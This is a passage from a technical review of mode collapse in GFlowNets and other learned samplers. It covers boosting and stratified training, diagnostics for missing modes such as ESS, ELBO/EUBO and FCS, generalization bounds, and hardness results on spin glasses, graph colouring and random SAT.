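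ACE can also fail under some settings. On the rings, training was stable with β = 0.25 but often made no progress with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.4 or more.

### Boosting

Boosted GFlowNets train several samplers in sequence and keep them all. After training the first, the program freezes it and estimates its implied reward R̂(x). The next sampler trains on the remaining reward, R(x) − R̂(x). In the two-mode example, this is zero on A and equal to R(x) on B, so a second sampler that learns it has Z₂ = 1, the same as Z₁. To draw an object, the program picks a sampler with probability proportional to its learned Z and runs it.

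In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues give two versions of the loss. The target-residual version subtracts R̂(x), the reward implied by the earlier samplers, from the true reward R(x), and needs a safeguard because the difference can become negative. The flow-additive version instead trains the new sampler so that its implied reward and R̂(x) add up to R(x). If the earlier samplers already match the target, another sampler learns Z = 0 and has no effect.

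The new sampler no longer gains anything by stopping in the region that trapped the first one. On the chain of 100 states, it could quickly learn to pass the first ten if an earlier sampler had already accounted for them. It would still have to cross the next 89, and boosting doesn't guide it toward new modes.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues compared a single sampler with several boosted samplers on a 31 × 31 grid, giving each approach 10,000 training epochs in total. On a target with two rings, the single sampler learned only the inner ring, and the first booster added the outer one. This reduced the L1 distance, averaged over the grid's 961 cells, from 0.0017 to 0.00026, which corresponds to a drop in total variation distance from about 0.82 to 0.12.

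Progress was slower on the target with eight bumps. With one, two and three samplers, the distances were 0.0018, 0.0016 and 0.0013, which correspond to total variation distances of about 0.86, 0.77 and 0.62. Covering one, two or three of eight equal bumps would give 0.875, 0.75 or 0.625, so each added sampler seems to have covered about one more bump. A single sampler with 30% random steps did as well as three boosted ones on this target, but random steps hardly helped it on the rings.

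On the peptide task, results varied widely between runs. With 30% random steps, a single sampler found about 5,000 peptides above the threshold, and two samplers with the target-residual loss found about 60,000. With 10% random steps, the averages were 70,000 and 114,000, and the standard deviations were as large as the gap between them. The paper claims gains in every condition, but its own figures contradict this for the flow-additive version, which found 163 peptides with 30% random steps.

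### Dividing the objects in advance

Boosting determines during training which GFlowNet covers which objects. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) instead fixes this beforehand by sorting the objects into groups called strata, for instance by the number of steps needed to build them. A single network takes the stratum's number k as an extra input and learns a separate Z_k for each stratum. The program blocks any step that would make stratum k unreachable, so every walk for that stratum ends inside it. To draw a sample, the program chooses k with probability proportional to Z_k and then builds an object in that stratum.

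In one test, the objects are 256 positions on a line, with peaks near each end, and the strata are thirds of the line. A walk for the last third can't stop before position 171, so it always gets past the peak near the start. A single GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps to fit this target equally well. The valley is fairly mild, though, since the reward in the middle is about 0.8% of the peak.

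On sets drawn from up to 64 items, grouping the sets by size cut the number of training steps by more than half. On a two-dimensional grid with four modes, dividing the grid into strata by distance from the start helped about as much as giving each mode its own stratum. The strata therefore don't have to match the modes exactly, as long as they prevent all the samples from coming from the easiest region. If one stratum contains many modes at unknown positions, the sampler can still collapse onto a few of them.

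Computation also limits the choice of strata. If a stratum contains the sets whose items have a total weight in a given range, deciding whether a half-built set can still reach that range is as hard as the subset-sum problem. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Counting how many items come from a chosen list is easy, so da Silva and colleagues define the strata by such counts. They leave automatic ways of choosing strata to future work.

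### Cost and reach

The right method depends partly on whether evaluating rewards or updating networks takes more resources. If each reward requires a laboratory test or a long simulation, training a second network adds relatively little to the total. If rewards are quick to evaluate, training two networks can nearly double the compute a run needs.

| Method | Extra networks | Extra reward evaluations | Where it can find modes |
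|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps, tempering | None | None | Within a few unusual steps of familiar paths |
| Replay | None | None for stored objects | Around objects already found |
| Local search | None | One for each new rebuilt object | Around objects already found |
| Teacher, loss-guided sampler, ACE | One | None, but the samplers share the budget | Distant regions, if the second sampler can reach them |
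| Boosting | One per stage | None, if the stages share the budget | Regions that earlier stages left, if the new stage can reach them |
| Strata | None with a shared network | None | Distant regions that fall in another stratum |

Kim and colleagues gave the Teacher no more reward evaluations than the other methods. The Teacher produced half of the training paths, so the Student produced fewer of its own. Dall'Antonia and colleagues likewise halved ACE's batch size because each round draws one batch from the main sampler and another from the explorer.

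Boosting takes more computation as samplers accumulate, because each new sampler needs the implied rewards of all the earlier ones. With N earlier samplers and K paths for each estimate, every object requires about K · N extra path calculations. These calculations use the networks and not the reward function. Da Silva and colleagues measured almost the same time per training step with strata as for a single GFlowNet.

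In the grid experiments with loss-guided and novelty-seeking samplers, all methods improved at about the same rate once they had found every mode. Researchers could therefore drop the second sampler at that point and continue training on-policy without the extra computation, if they could tell when the last mode had been found.

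## How can one tell that a mode is missing?

Most checks on a trained sampler use only the objects it produces. A sampler that covers only a few modes can pass all of these checks, because they measure how well it matches the target in the regions it visits. Detecting a missing mode requires information from outside the sampler, such as draws from the target or an independent estimate of Z.

### Checks that a collapsed sampler can pass

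The sampler described earlier reproduces one of two equal modes, A, exactly and never produces the other, B. Its average TB loss on its own paths is zero. If the modes are mirror images, its average reward is also correct, since A contains the same rewards as B.

Another common check uses importance weights, here w(x) = R(x)/P(x). For a perfect sampler, every weight equals Z. The collapsed sampler gives each object in A twice the correct probability, so every weight equals Z/2. The variance is zero in both cases. Researchers usually report it as the effective sample size, which for n samples is

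ESS = (sum of w)² / (n · sum of w²)

and equals 1 when all the weights are the same. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that the ESS is exactly 1 for any sampler that is correct on some modes and omits the rest, however much probability the omitted modes hold. In a test with eight bell-shaped modes, a sampler that matched one of them had an ESS of about 0.99 while missing 87% of the target.

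A real network would leave B some small probability, say 0.001. The ESS over unlimited samples would be 0.004, but about nine in ten batches of 100 samples would contain nothing from B and have an ESS of 1. A sudden drop in the ESS is therefore good evidence of a neglected mode, but a steady high value is not evidence that all modes are present. The ESS works better when a sampler visits every mode but in the wrong proportions. If B had a probability of 0.1, the ESS would be 0.36, and almost any batch would reveal the imbalance.

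The loss curve can be smooth even when a GFlowNet has collapsed onto one mode. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) trained GFlowNets on four-dimensional grids with a mode near each of the 16 corners. With 16 positions along each side, the GFlowNets found new modes during training and the loss spiked. With 32 positions, those trained with TB or flow matching typically stayed in a single mode, and their loss curves were smoother.

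A spike in the loss does not necessarily mean that the sampler is far from the target. Suppose a tree has 59,049 leaves with equal rewards, and the sampler is correct except that it gives one leaf a millionth of the probability it should. The total variation distance is about 1/59,049, but the loss on the path to that leaf is about 191.

### A lower and an upper bound on log Z

Two averages of the same quantity give more information. For a path τ that ends in x, let

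v(τ) = log [ R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) ]

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average of v(τ) over paths from the sampler. The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is the average of v(τ) over paths traced back from objects drawn from the target. These are the bounds quoted earlier for the Ising model. The ELBO is below log Z by the reverse KL over paths, and the EUBO is above it by the forward KL.

For the sampler that never produces B, the ELBO is only 0.69 below log Z, while the EUBO is infinite. If the sampler instead produces B once in a million samples on average, the EUBO is 6.2 above log Z. More generally, a sampler that fits a share s of the target perfectly and omits the rest has an ELBO of log Z − log(1/s), so losing 87% of the target lowers the ELBO by only 2.0. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) warns that a high ELBO can hide lost modes. *Beyond ELBOs*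 (2024) proposed the EUBO as a measure of coverage for this reason.

Kim and colleagues used both bounds to test their Teacher method on two continuous targets with known log Z. One is a mixture of 25 equal bell curves on a five-by-five grid in the plane. The other, Manywell, combines 16 independent two-dimensional distributions with two peaks each, which gives it 32 dimensions and 2^16 = 65,536 modes. The reported results are averages over five runs.

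| Training method | 25 modes: ELBO | 25 modes: EUBO | Manywell: ELBO | Manywell: EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy TB | −1.11 | 18.3 | 161.0 | 427.9 |
| Added random noise | −1.06 | 15.1 | 161.1 | 355.8 |
| Replay by reward | −0.75 | 12.1 | 161.1 | 379.6 |
| Replay by loss | −0.28 | 1.83 | 161.5 | 210.4 |
| Teacher | −0.14 | 0.12 | 163.5 | 165.8 |
| *True log Z* | *0* | *0* | *164.7* | *164.7* |

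On Manywell, on-policy TB and the Teacher differ far more in EUBO than in ELBO. The ELBO is 3.6 below log Z for on-policy TB and 1.2 below for the Teacher, while the EUBO is 263 above log Z for on-policy TB and only 1.1 above for the Teacher. An excess of 263 means that a typical path to a target sample is about 10^114 times less probable under the on-policy sampler than it should be.

The paper also reports an importance-weighted ELBO, which helps to show how much is missing. It is the logarithm of the average weight over 2,000 sampled paths. Xu proves that for a sampler confined to some of the modes, the average weight equals Z times those modes' share of the target. On Manywell, on-policy TB has an importance-weighted ELBO of 162.0, which corresponds to a share of about 7%. The heavier peak in each of the 16 parts holds about 85% of the probability, so the heaviest mode of the target holds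 0.85^16, or about 7%. On-policy TB therefore seems to have found one mode out of 65,536. Random noise and replay by reward also gave 162.0, while the Teacher's 164.68 corresponds to about 98%. On the 25-mode target, the same calculation gives about nine modes for on-policy TB and nearly all 25 for the Teacher.

The size of the EUBO alone doesn't show how much is missing. With two equal modes, lowering the sampler's probability of B from one in a million to 10^−100 raises the excess from 6.2 to 114, although the sampler has lost half the target in both cases. The EUBO can also miss rare modes. A set of 2,000 target samples has about an 82% chance of containing nothing from a mode with a probability of one in 10,000.

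The main obstacle is getting target samples. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) replaced the EUBO in an experiment on Sudoku puzzles because target samples weren't available. Its substitute randomly alters each puzzle's known solution to make two other completed boards. The substitute doesn't give an upper bound on log Z, and it covers only boards within 20 digit changes of the known solution.

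### Mode counts, distances and reward tests

Counting modes requires no target samples, but the count depends on what qualifies as a mode and when the modes are counted. Lei and colleagues tested several methods on designing RNA sequences of 14 letters, a task that has 8,967 modes by their definition. Adaptive Teachers found 5,397 of them during training, but only 605 appeared in 100,000 samples from the finished sampler. Lei and colleagues' own method, Stable GFlowNets, found fewer during training (3,483) but produced more afterwards (704). Even a perfect sampler might not produce all 8,967 in 100,000 draws, so these counts can rank the methods but don't show how much of the target each one covers.

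A sampler can also find many modes while sampling from the wrong distribution. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues examined two variants that give the network credit for partial objects. If the training code does not set the flow at each finished object equal to its reward, these variants sample in proportion to R(x) times an arbitrary learned factor. Samplers with this flaw found more high-reward objects than ordinary TB, and their best objects had a higher average reward, but they did not match the target distribution. One variant's main author confirmed to da Silva and colleagues that the code for a published experiment had this flaw.

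Those samplers also scored 100% on a popular accuracy measure, which divides the samples' average reward by the target's and caps the result at 100%. Ordinary TB, which was much closer to the target, scored 94% on sets and 81% on multisets. In the two-bit example, the target's average reward is 3.5, so a sampler that always produced 11, which has a reward of 5, would score 100%.

Comparing the whole distribution of rewards is stricter. Shen, Bengio and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of whether samples fit a given distribution. On biochemical tasks small enough for a computer to list every object, they found that GFlowNets often kept producing too many low-reward objects even after long training. The test would also detect the loss of a mode whose rewards differ from those of the other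 modes. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it compares only rewards, so a sampler that had lost one of two mirror-image modes would pass.

Some papers check a sampler by computing the rank correlation between reward and the logarithm of the sampler's probability. This correlation depends only on the order of the objects, so it can be perfect even when the sampler draws them in the wrong proportions.

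The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all objects, detects a lost mirror image. It is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2 and equals 1 for the sampler that covers only A. On Lei and colleagues' four-dimensional grid of side 32, TB and flow matching both scored 1.875, identical across runs to three decimals. That is exactly the distance for a sampler that covers one of 16 equal modes.

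Small L1 distances are harder to interpret when they are estimated from samples. On that grid, 65,536 cells hold nearly all the probability, and the measurement used 100,000 samples, so most of those cells should receive only one or two. Random variation alone would give a perfect sampler an L1 distance of about 0.62. A sampler that missed one of the 16 modes and fitted the others perfectly would get about 0.66, the same as the best method in the paper. One therefore can't tell from this measurement whether a sampler has a small error everywhere or is missing one mode.

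### Flow Consistency in Subgraphs

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids both Z and the full list of objects, called Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS). The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a random group S of objects.
2. Divide each object's reward by the total reward of the group.
3. Divide the sampler's probability for each object by its total probability for the group.
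4. Find the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, and average it over many groups.

If many paths lead to an object, the program estimates its probability P(x) by tracing paths back from x and averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x).

Suppose a sampler for the two-bit target produces 11 only 1% of the time and each of the other strings 33% of the time. In the group {01, 11}, string 11 should have 5/6 of the probability but gets about 3%, so the distance is 0.80. In the group {00, 01}, the distance is zero. The FCS, averaged over all six pairs, is 0.40, while the true total variation distance is 0.62.

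Da Silva and colleagues prove that the FCS is zero exactly when the total variation distance is zero, provided that every group of the chosen size has some chance of being selected. They also show that, under a particular way of drawing groups of β objects out of N, the two differ by at most N/(2β) times the largest error in any group's total probability. Their set-building task has about 601 million possible sets, so with groups of 128 this factor is about 2.3 million. The bound is then informative only if the error in every group's total probability is less than about four parts in ten million.

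In experiments, the FCS tracked the true distance much better than that bound guarantees, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it was up to 1,000 times as fast to compute. It also detected the faulty GFlowNet variants that the accuracy measure had scored at 100%. But in both correlation tests, the logarithm of the reward was a sum of separate contributions from each item or position, so the targets had no separated modes for a sampler to miss.

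In practice, a fixed policy draws the groups, so the result depends on which objects that policy samples. For the sampler that covers only A, a group drawn entirely from A gives a distance of zero. If all objects have the same reward and the fixed policy reaches B once in a thousand draws, the FCS is about 0.001, although the true distance is 0.5. A policy that reached both modes equally often would give the correct value.

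### A certificate that needs target samples

Lei and colleagues used the loss to bound the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the target. If the TB loss is at most c² on every path, the two sides of the balance condition differ by a factor of at most e^c. Summing over all paths shows that the learned Z is also within a factor of e^c of the true value. The sampler therefore gives each object at least e^(−2c) times its target probability, so the distance is at most 1 − e^(−2c), or about 0.10 for c = 0.05.

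Checking every path is impossible, so they draw m paths from the target and n from the sampler. If all of them have a loss of at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α,

total variation distance ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

The terms with m and n allow for badly balanced paths that the test happened not to draw. With c = 0.05, a thousand paths of each kind and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.11.

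The result needs both the sampler's own paths and paths from target samples, because the sampler that covers only A would pass any number of checks on its own paths. Each target sample has an even chance of landing in B, so ten samples would all miss B only about once in a thousand tests. A thousand samples could easily miss a mode with a target probability of one in 10,000, and the bound allows for this.

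For the RNA task, Lei and colleagues drew the target paths from a store of the 10,000 highest-reward sequences found so far. The certificate therefore applies only to how the sampler divides probability among those sequences. They note that the certificate extends to the whole target if the store holds nearly all the reward and the learned Z is close to the total reward in the store. But a store filled by a collapsed sampler could appear to meet both conditions, because nobody has measured the reward outside it.

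### Testing without target samples

An independent estimate of log Z can expose a missing mode. In the Manywell experiment, the on-policy sampler's weighted estimate of log Z was 162.0, while GGNS, a gradient-guided sampling method, gave 164.4. The difference would show that the on-policy sampler had missed about 90% of the target. But sequential Monte Carlo, another standard method, gave only 149.7, which would have suggested that nothing was missing. The comparison also can't detect a mode that is present but far too rare, because once a sampler visits every mode, the expected value of its average weight is Z, however wrong the proportions are.

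Xu instead searches the target directly for modes by starting many optimization runs from scattered points. Xu estimates the probability p_j of each peak j from its height and curvature, and takes q_j to be the fraction of the sampler's outputs that fall nearest to that peak. The missing mass is the sum of p_j − q_j over the peaks where this difference is positive. If the target has two equal modes and the sampler covers only one, the missing mass is 0.5.

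On two 16-dimensional targets with 32 modes, this estimate was within about 0.001 of the truth and took 2.7% as much computation as training. Xu also trained the same type of sampler twice with one setting changed, and the search detected that both versions had failed. One version reached a single mode and missed 57% of the target, while the other reached all 32 modes but put 56% of the probability in the wrong places.

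The method includes a check that compares the modes found with those found in a quarter as many runs. Across 60 tests, 16 results passed this check, and 15 of them were accurate. In the inaccurate one, both searches had found the same four of the eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29. If only one starting point in 10,000 leads to a mode, a search with 1,024 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and the comparison will not show that it is missing.

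Xu found no temperature at which the check was useful for a more rugged target, a cluster of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 stable arrangements. At low temperatures, one arrangement held all the probability, so there was no second mode to miss. At higher temperatures, several arrangements mattered, but the share of the probability that the search captured was too small or too variable for the check to be reliable.

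Scientific theories are discrete and have no gradients, so this search would not apply to them directly. But the program can test the sampler on any theory that someone can write down, by tracing a path back from it and comparing the two sides of the balance condition. This would show whether the sampler undersamples an established theory. One can also test independently trained samplers this way on the theories that the others find. Younis and colleagues train populations of GFlowNets to miss different modes, so that a mode is lost only if all of them miss it.

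If a program draws a theory from the prior and then uses it to generate a dataset, that theory is an exact sample from the posterior for that dataset. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the average gap between the EUBO and the ELBO for an instance-conditioned sampler. A small average gap would be good evidence that the sampler isn't missing modes on datasets like the simulated ones. It would be weaker evidence for a real dataset that the prior would rarely generate, and the test provides no sample from that dataset's posterior.

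No finite search can rule out another mode without additional assumptions about the target. Xu proves that for any number of evaluations at finite precision, two targets can agree at every point examined, yet the sampler can miss almost none of the probability in one and nearly all of it in the other, where it lies in an extra peak far from those points.

A prior over theories only slightly limits how much reward an undiscovered theory could have. With discrete data, the likelihood is at most 1, so a theory with a prior of 2^−100 can't have a reward above 2^−100. But if the best known theory gives a large dataset a likelihood of 2^−10,000, an undiscovered theory with that prior could still outweigh it by a factor of more than 2^9,900.

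## How do learned samplers fare on the hardest targets?

On the original grid, a GFlowNet can predict modes it has never visited, because the modes at the corners follow a single rule. The hardest targets either have no such rule or have one that takes a lot of computation to apply. Many test cases come from statistical physics because its theory predicts which targets should be hard.

### Predicting objects outside the training data

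Atanackovic and Bengio tested generalization on their 72,296 small graphs by hiding a tenth of them from training. They randomly picked graphs with at least six nodes and hid each one along with every graph that further steps could produce from it. They computed the exact flows and forward policy, and trained networks to reproduce these values for the visible graphs. Because the networks learned from exact values, neither exploration nor the balance loss could affect how well they extended the pattern to the hidden graphs.

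The networks generalized well, and their policies were mostly closer to the target than those of GFlowNets trained in the usual way with access to every graph. But the exact flow through a visible graph includes the rewards of hidden graphs further down, so the training values leaked information about the test. A real GFlowNet gets only the rewards of the graphs it visits. Atanackovic and Bengio allowed the leak because they wanted to know how hard the flows themselves are to learn.

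In a second experiment, GFlowNets were trained with a balance loss on paths to the visible graphs alone, which avoids the leak. These networks estimated the rewards of hidden graphs reasonably well, even when their policies sampled graphs in the wrong proportions. But in both experiments the hidden graphs followed the same rule as the visible ones, such as the one about neighbours of the opposite colour. The results are evidence that a network can extend a rule to hidden graphs, but they don't test whether it can find a mode that the rule doesn't predict.

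Atanackovic and Bengio shuffled the rewards among the graphs to see what happens when rewards follow no rule. Networks then took much longer to fit them, and the training error stayed flat at first before falling, which is typical of memorization. The exact policy for the shuffled rewards was still easier to fit than random numbers, because flows depend on how the graphs connect. But this comparison used only training data. After shuffling, nothing about a graph held out of training would help a network predict its reward.

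Training on most of the objects isn't enough either, as da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*. In their example, a GFlowNet builds sets of a fixed size from a list of items, and the logarithm of a set's reward is the sum of its items' values. The training paths never include item 1. With sets of three items from a list of 32, the training data can still cover the 90.6% of sets that leave item 1 out.

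In a test with this level of coverage, the GFlowNet failed to learn the target, while ordinary training with some random steps succeeded. The rule is so simple that a single set containing item 1 would reveal that item's value, and with it the rewards of all the other missing sets. But item 1's value can't be inferred from any amount of data about the other 31 items. Dall'Antonia and colleagues also identify poor exploration as a limit on generalization.

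### What the generalization bounds guarantee

Da Silva and colleagues also proved the first informative bounds on a GFlowNet's error outside its training data. They measured this error with FCS, described earlier, which always lies between 0 and 1. They used 18,000 of 30,000 independent paths to find a starting distribution over the network's weights, then trained on all 30,000 and computed the bound on the remaining 12,000.

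The bound is the measured error plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the final and starting distributions over weights. For example, if the measured error is 0.10 and this divergence is 100, the true error is at most about 0.15 with 95% confidence. The bounds were informative on all four test problems: sets, multisets, sequences and a DNA-binding task.

The guarantee applies to new paths from the same source as the training paths, so a mode that this source almost never reaches has almost no effect on the guarantee. In the example with the missing item, a GFlowNet could have an excellent bound for paths that leave out item 1 and still be wrong about every set that contains it.

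Another of their theorems bounds the forward KL divergence from the target. Its penalty grows with path length and the number of choices at each step, and is larger for targets that concentrate their probability on few paths. This fits the intuition that large, spiky targets are harder to learn. But the theorem assumes that the training paths are sampled from the target itself, so every mode already appears in the data in the right proportion.

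Da Silva and colleagues address this by splitting the construction graph into branches and training a separate GFlowNet on each. A final GFlowNet then learns how much flow to send into each branch. This method found high-reward objects faster and matched the target more closely than a single GFlowNet. As with the strata described earlier, splitting the graph ensures that training covers every branch, but each GFlowNet still has to find the modes in its own branch.

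### One hidden string

Suppose the objects are strings of 60 bits. One string, picked at random, has a reward of 2^60 − 1, and every other string has a reward of 1. That string then has exactly half of the probability, and the other rewards give no clue to which string it is.

A program that evaluates a billion strings finds the hidden random 60-bit string with probability at most 10^9/2^60, or about 10^−9. Every evaluation returns 1 until the program hits the hidden string, so the strings it tries before then don't depend on which string is hidden. This limit applies equally to MCMC, tempering, replay and a second sampler that looks for high loss. At a million evaluations per second, it would take about 18,000 years to have an even chance of success.

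A GFlowNet trained on this target would learn to produce all strings equally often, and its loss could be zero on every path it drew, as in the two-mode example. A correct sampler that writes the string from left to right would match the hidden string's first bit three quarters of the time, but the rewards seen in training give no evidence about whether that bit is 0 or 1.

If the reward also rose even slightly with each bit that matched the hidden string, 61 evaluations would be enough to find it, one for any starting string and one after flipping each of the 60 bits.

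The argument also assumes that the program can only evaluate rewards. A description of the reward may reveal more. For example, 60 independent equations, each stating whether the sum of some group of bits is even or odd, can determine a single string of 60 bits. A program that could only check whether a string satisfied all the equations would do no better than before, but one that could read the equations would find the string by elimination in a few hundred thousand steps.

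### Coloring a random graph

Physicists have studied many targets that fall between the grid and the hidden string. In these models, each arrangement x of N variables has an energy H(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−H(x)/T), where T is the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on low-energy arrangements. In a spin glass, the variables are spins of +1 or −1, and random couplings make some neighbours tend to match and others differ. Usually no arrangement satisfies every pair, but many very different ones may come close.

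Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, tested autoregressive networks on such targets. An autoregressive network picks the variables one at a time in a fixed order, taking into account the values it has already picked. It has the same form as the forward policy of a GFlowNet that builds strings from left to right. The experiments compared three ways to train it:

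- Training on true samples from the target, which minimizes the forward KL.
- Variational training on the network's own samples, which minimizes the reverse KL.
- Sequential tempering, which starts with true samples at a high temperature. The trained network then helps to produce samples at a slightly lower temperature, a new round of training uses those, and so on.

Ciarella and colleagues corrected the networks' errors by using their outputs as proposals in MCMC. If p is the target's probability and q the network's, the chain moves from x to a proposed y with probability

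min( 1, p(y) · q(x) / ( p(x) · q(y) ) )

The chain would accept every proposal from a perfect network, so a high acceptance rate is a good sign. But the rate may also be high when the network has collapsed onto one mode and the chain never leaves that mode.

The networks did very well on a two-dimensional spin glass of 10 × 10 spins. With sequential tempering, the chain accepted nearly all proposals at every temperature tested. At T = 1/1.5, the lowest temperature at which the comparison was practical, a local MCMC chain needed about 0.12 seconds on a laptop to produce an independent arrangement, while the network needed about 0.001 seconds. Training took about five minutes per temperature, long enough for the local chain to produce about 2,500 independent arrangements, so the network saves time only if someone needs more than that. Ciarella and colleagues suspected that a lattice this small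 isn't really hard, since a standard solver quickly finds its two lowest-energy arrangements.

Graph colouring was much harder. The task was to give each of 250 nodes one of ten colours, with the energy equal to the number of links between nodes of the same colour. The links were random, with an average of 40 per node. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the target for large graphs of this kind has exponentially many separated modes, so the time local MCMC takes grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

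All three training schemes failed well above that temperature. Trained on 100,000 true samples, the network gave usable proposals at T = 1, but the acceptance rate fell exponentially as 1/T increased, and the method failed by T = 0.5. Variational training gave arrangements with the right energy down to about T = 0.3, but their variety shrank much too quickly. The chain still accepted many of the network's proposals, but it stayed in the small part of the target that the network had learned. Sequential tempering failed because it depends on training with samples, which had failed even with true samples.

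### Separating representation from exploration

True samples include the modes in the right proportions, so if a network trained on them still fails, poor exploration isn't the cause. On the coloring problem, Ciarella and colleagues concluded that their networks weren't expressive enough to fit the target at lower temperatures, which better exploration would not have solved.

The experiment leaves open whether some other network could represent the target. Larger networks, including some designed for graphs, fitted the training samples too closely and became less accurate on new ones, so too little data may also have been a problem. Ciarella and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive network with more samples might do better, but point out that 100,000 samples is already a lot for a problem of this size. They also tested whether the interchangeable colours caused the failure, since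 relabelling ten colours gives more than 3.6 million equivalent versions of each arrangement. Adding small random preferences for particular colours removed this symmetry but didn't help.

In a contrasting example from the same paper, the network could represent the target but training still failed. The target is a magnet with the same two modes as the Ising model, but every spin tends to match every other, not just its neighbours. A very simple network trained on true samples reproduces both modes. It picks the first spin at random, which determines the sample's mode, then strongly favours the same value for each later spin. Variational training of the same kind of network nearly always collapsed onto one mode when there were many spins.

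In the coloring problem, the first choice can divide the modes into at most ten groups, far fewer than the number of modes, so the network has to select a mode over many steps. At each step, it needs to estimate the total probability of all the modes that fit the choices made so far. This helps explain why a network can handle two modes easily and still fail on a target with exponentially many.

### A phase transition during generation

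Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, found a more general obstacle. They describe each step of these samplers as a denoising problem, which means estimating a complete object from partial information about it. An autoregressive sampler uses the variables already set to estimate the next one. A diffusion sampler uses a noisy version of all the variables to estimate their average values without the noise. Flow-based samplers do the same but follow a deterministic path. In each case, the information grows from none to complete as the sampler builds the object.

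On some hard targets, the best estimate jumps from vague to precise as the information increases, rather than improving smoothly as it does on easy targets. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes. An efficient algorithm can keep giving a vague estimate when it already has enough information for a precise one, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. No known efficient method gives the right answer over this range of information. A sampler that passes through the range takes steps with the wrong probabilities, so its final objects come from the wrong distribution.

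MCMC doesn't build objects from partial information, so it avoids this obstacle but faces others. Ghio and colleagues compared the two approaches on two classes of problem:

| Problem | Conditions | MCMC | Flow, diffusion and autoregressive samplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-like models, including some random constraint problems | High temperature | Efficient | Efficient |
| | Intermediate temperature | Efficient | Inefficient |
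| | Low temperature | Inefficient | Inefficient |
| Recovering a signal from noisy data | Low noise | Efficient | Efficient |
| | Intermediate noise | Inefficient | Efficient |
| | High noise, signal still recoverable in principle | Inefficient | Inefficient |

At intermediate temperatures in the glass-like models, a local MCMC chain can still move around the whole target, but a sampler that builds an object step by step goes through a phase transition partway. An MCMC chain gets stuck in the signal problems at intermediate noise, while algorithms that pass estimates between the variables can still recover the signal, so a sampler that uses such an algorithm for each step still works.

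The analysis assumes a very large system and a denoiser as good as the best efficient algorithms known. A trained network may well do worse, and to do better it would have to beat those algorithms. The networks failed on graph coloring at a temperature where local MCMC still worked, which resembles the intermediate row for glass-like models. But they may also have failed for other reasons, since they were far from ideal denoisers.

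### Recent tests on constraint problems

Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating from Discrete Distributions Using Diffusions*, tested trained networks against this kind of theory. One of their problems is random 4-SAT, in which each constraint rules out one of the 16 possible combinations of four true-or-false variables. The target gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

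Theory predicts that the solutions form one well-connected set until there are about 9.38 constraints per variable. Above this density, they split into exponentially many groups that lie far apart, and researchers expect that no efficient sampler exists. But a sampler that fills in the variables one at a time in random order should begin to fail at a lower density, about 8.05, because fixing some variables leaves a smaller problem whose solutions can split into separate groups even when those of the original problem don't. With 300 variables and 2,700 constraints, the density is 9, so the full set of solutions is well connected but the sampler would have trouble partway through.

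Bhatt and colleagues trained networks on solutions to many random problems. Each network estimated a variable from the part of the problem within a few links of it, so these were instance-conditioned samplers. They were nearly as successful as samplers based on belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly passes estimates between variables and constraints. Theorists expect belief propagation to be close to the best efficient method. Diffusion samplers that add noise to all the variables at once did better than those that reveal one variable at a time.

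This result is much better than the one on graph coloring, but other algorithms had supplied the training solutions, so the networks didn't have to discover any modes. Success also required only that the output satisfy every constraint, so a sampler could succeed and still favour some groups of solutions over others. In a separate check, Bhatt and colleagues found that the solutions were roughly evenly distributed, but they report this check at a density of 2, far below the difficult range.

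The order in which the sampler filled in the bits made a large difference. In random 4-XORSAT, each equation fixes whether the sum of four bits is even or odd. The solutions split into separate groups at about 0.77 equations per bit, but sampling in a random order is predicted to work only up to about 0.56. To find a better order, a program repeatedly removes a bit that appears in only one equation, along with that equation. The sampler then fills in the bits in the reverse order of their removal.

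For example, if *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* must have an even sum and *a* appears in no other equation, the sampler should set *b*, *c* and *d* first, then give *a* whatever value makes the sum even. Setting *a* earlier would put an extra condition on the other three bits, and that condition might conflict with their other equations. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the improved order works for almost all large random problems up to the 0.77 limit. They also prove that a popular alternative, which picks the next bit based on the algorithm's confidence about each one, does no better than a random order on XORSAT.

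No equally simple procedure exists for 4-SAT, but filling in the most constrained variables first raised the success rate, especially when the program re-ranked the variables after each step.

### Recent tests on spin glasses and lattices

Miyamoto, Ohzeki and Nishikawa (2026), in *Dynamical Criticality of a Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo algorithm*, returned to autoregressive networks trained on true samples. They tested the networks on a spin glass in which each spin tends to differ from its three randomly chosen neighbours. The tests were in the model's glassy phase, where local MCMC is slow. Unlike the coloring problem, this model enters its glassy phase through a continuous transition.

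With enough training data, the network cut the number of steps needed for an independent arrangement by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew with size, since doubling the number of spins multiplied the steps by about 1.7 for the network and by 2 for local MCMC. But doubling the spins also multiplied the number of training samples needed by about 2.8, and with 512 spins, performance was still improving at 524,288 samples. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that for large systems, producing the training samples would take longer than running a local MCMC chain.

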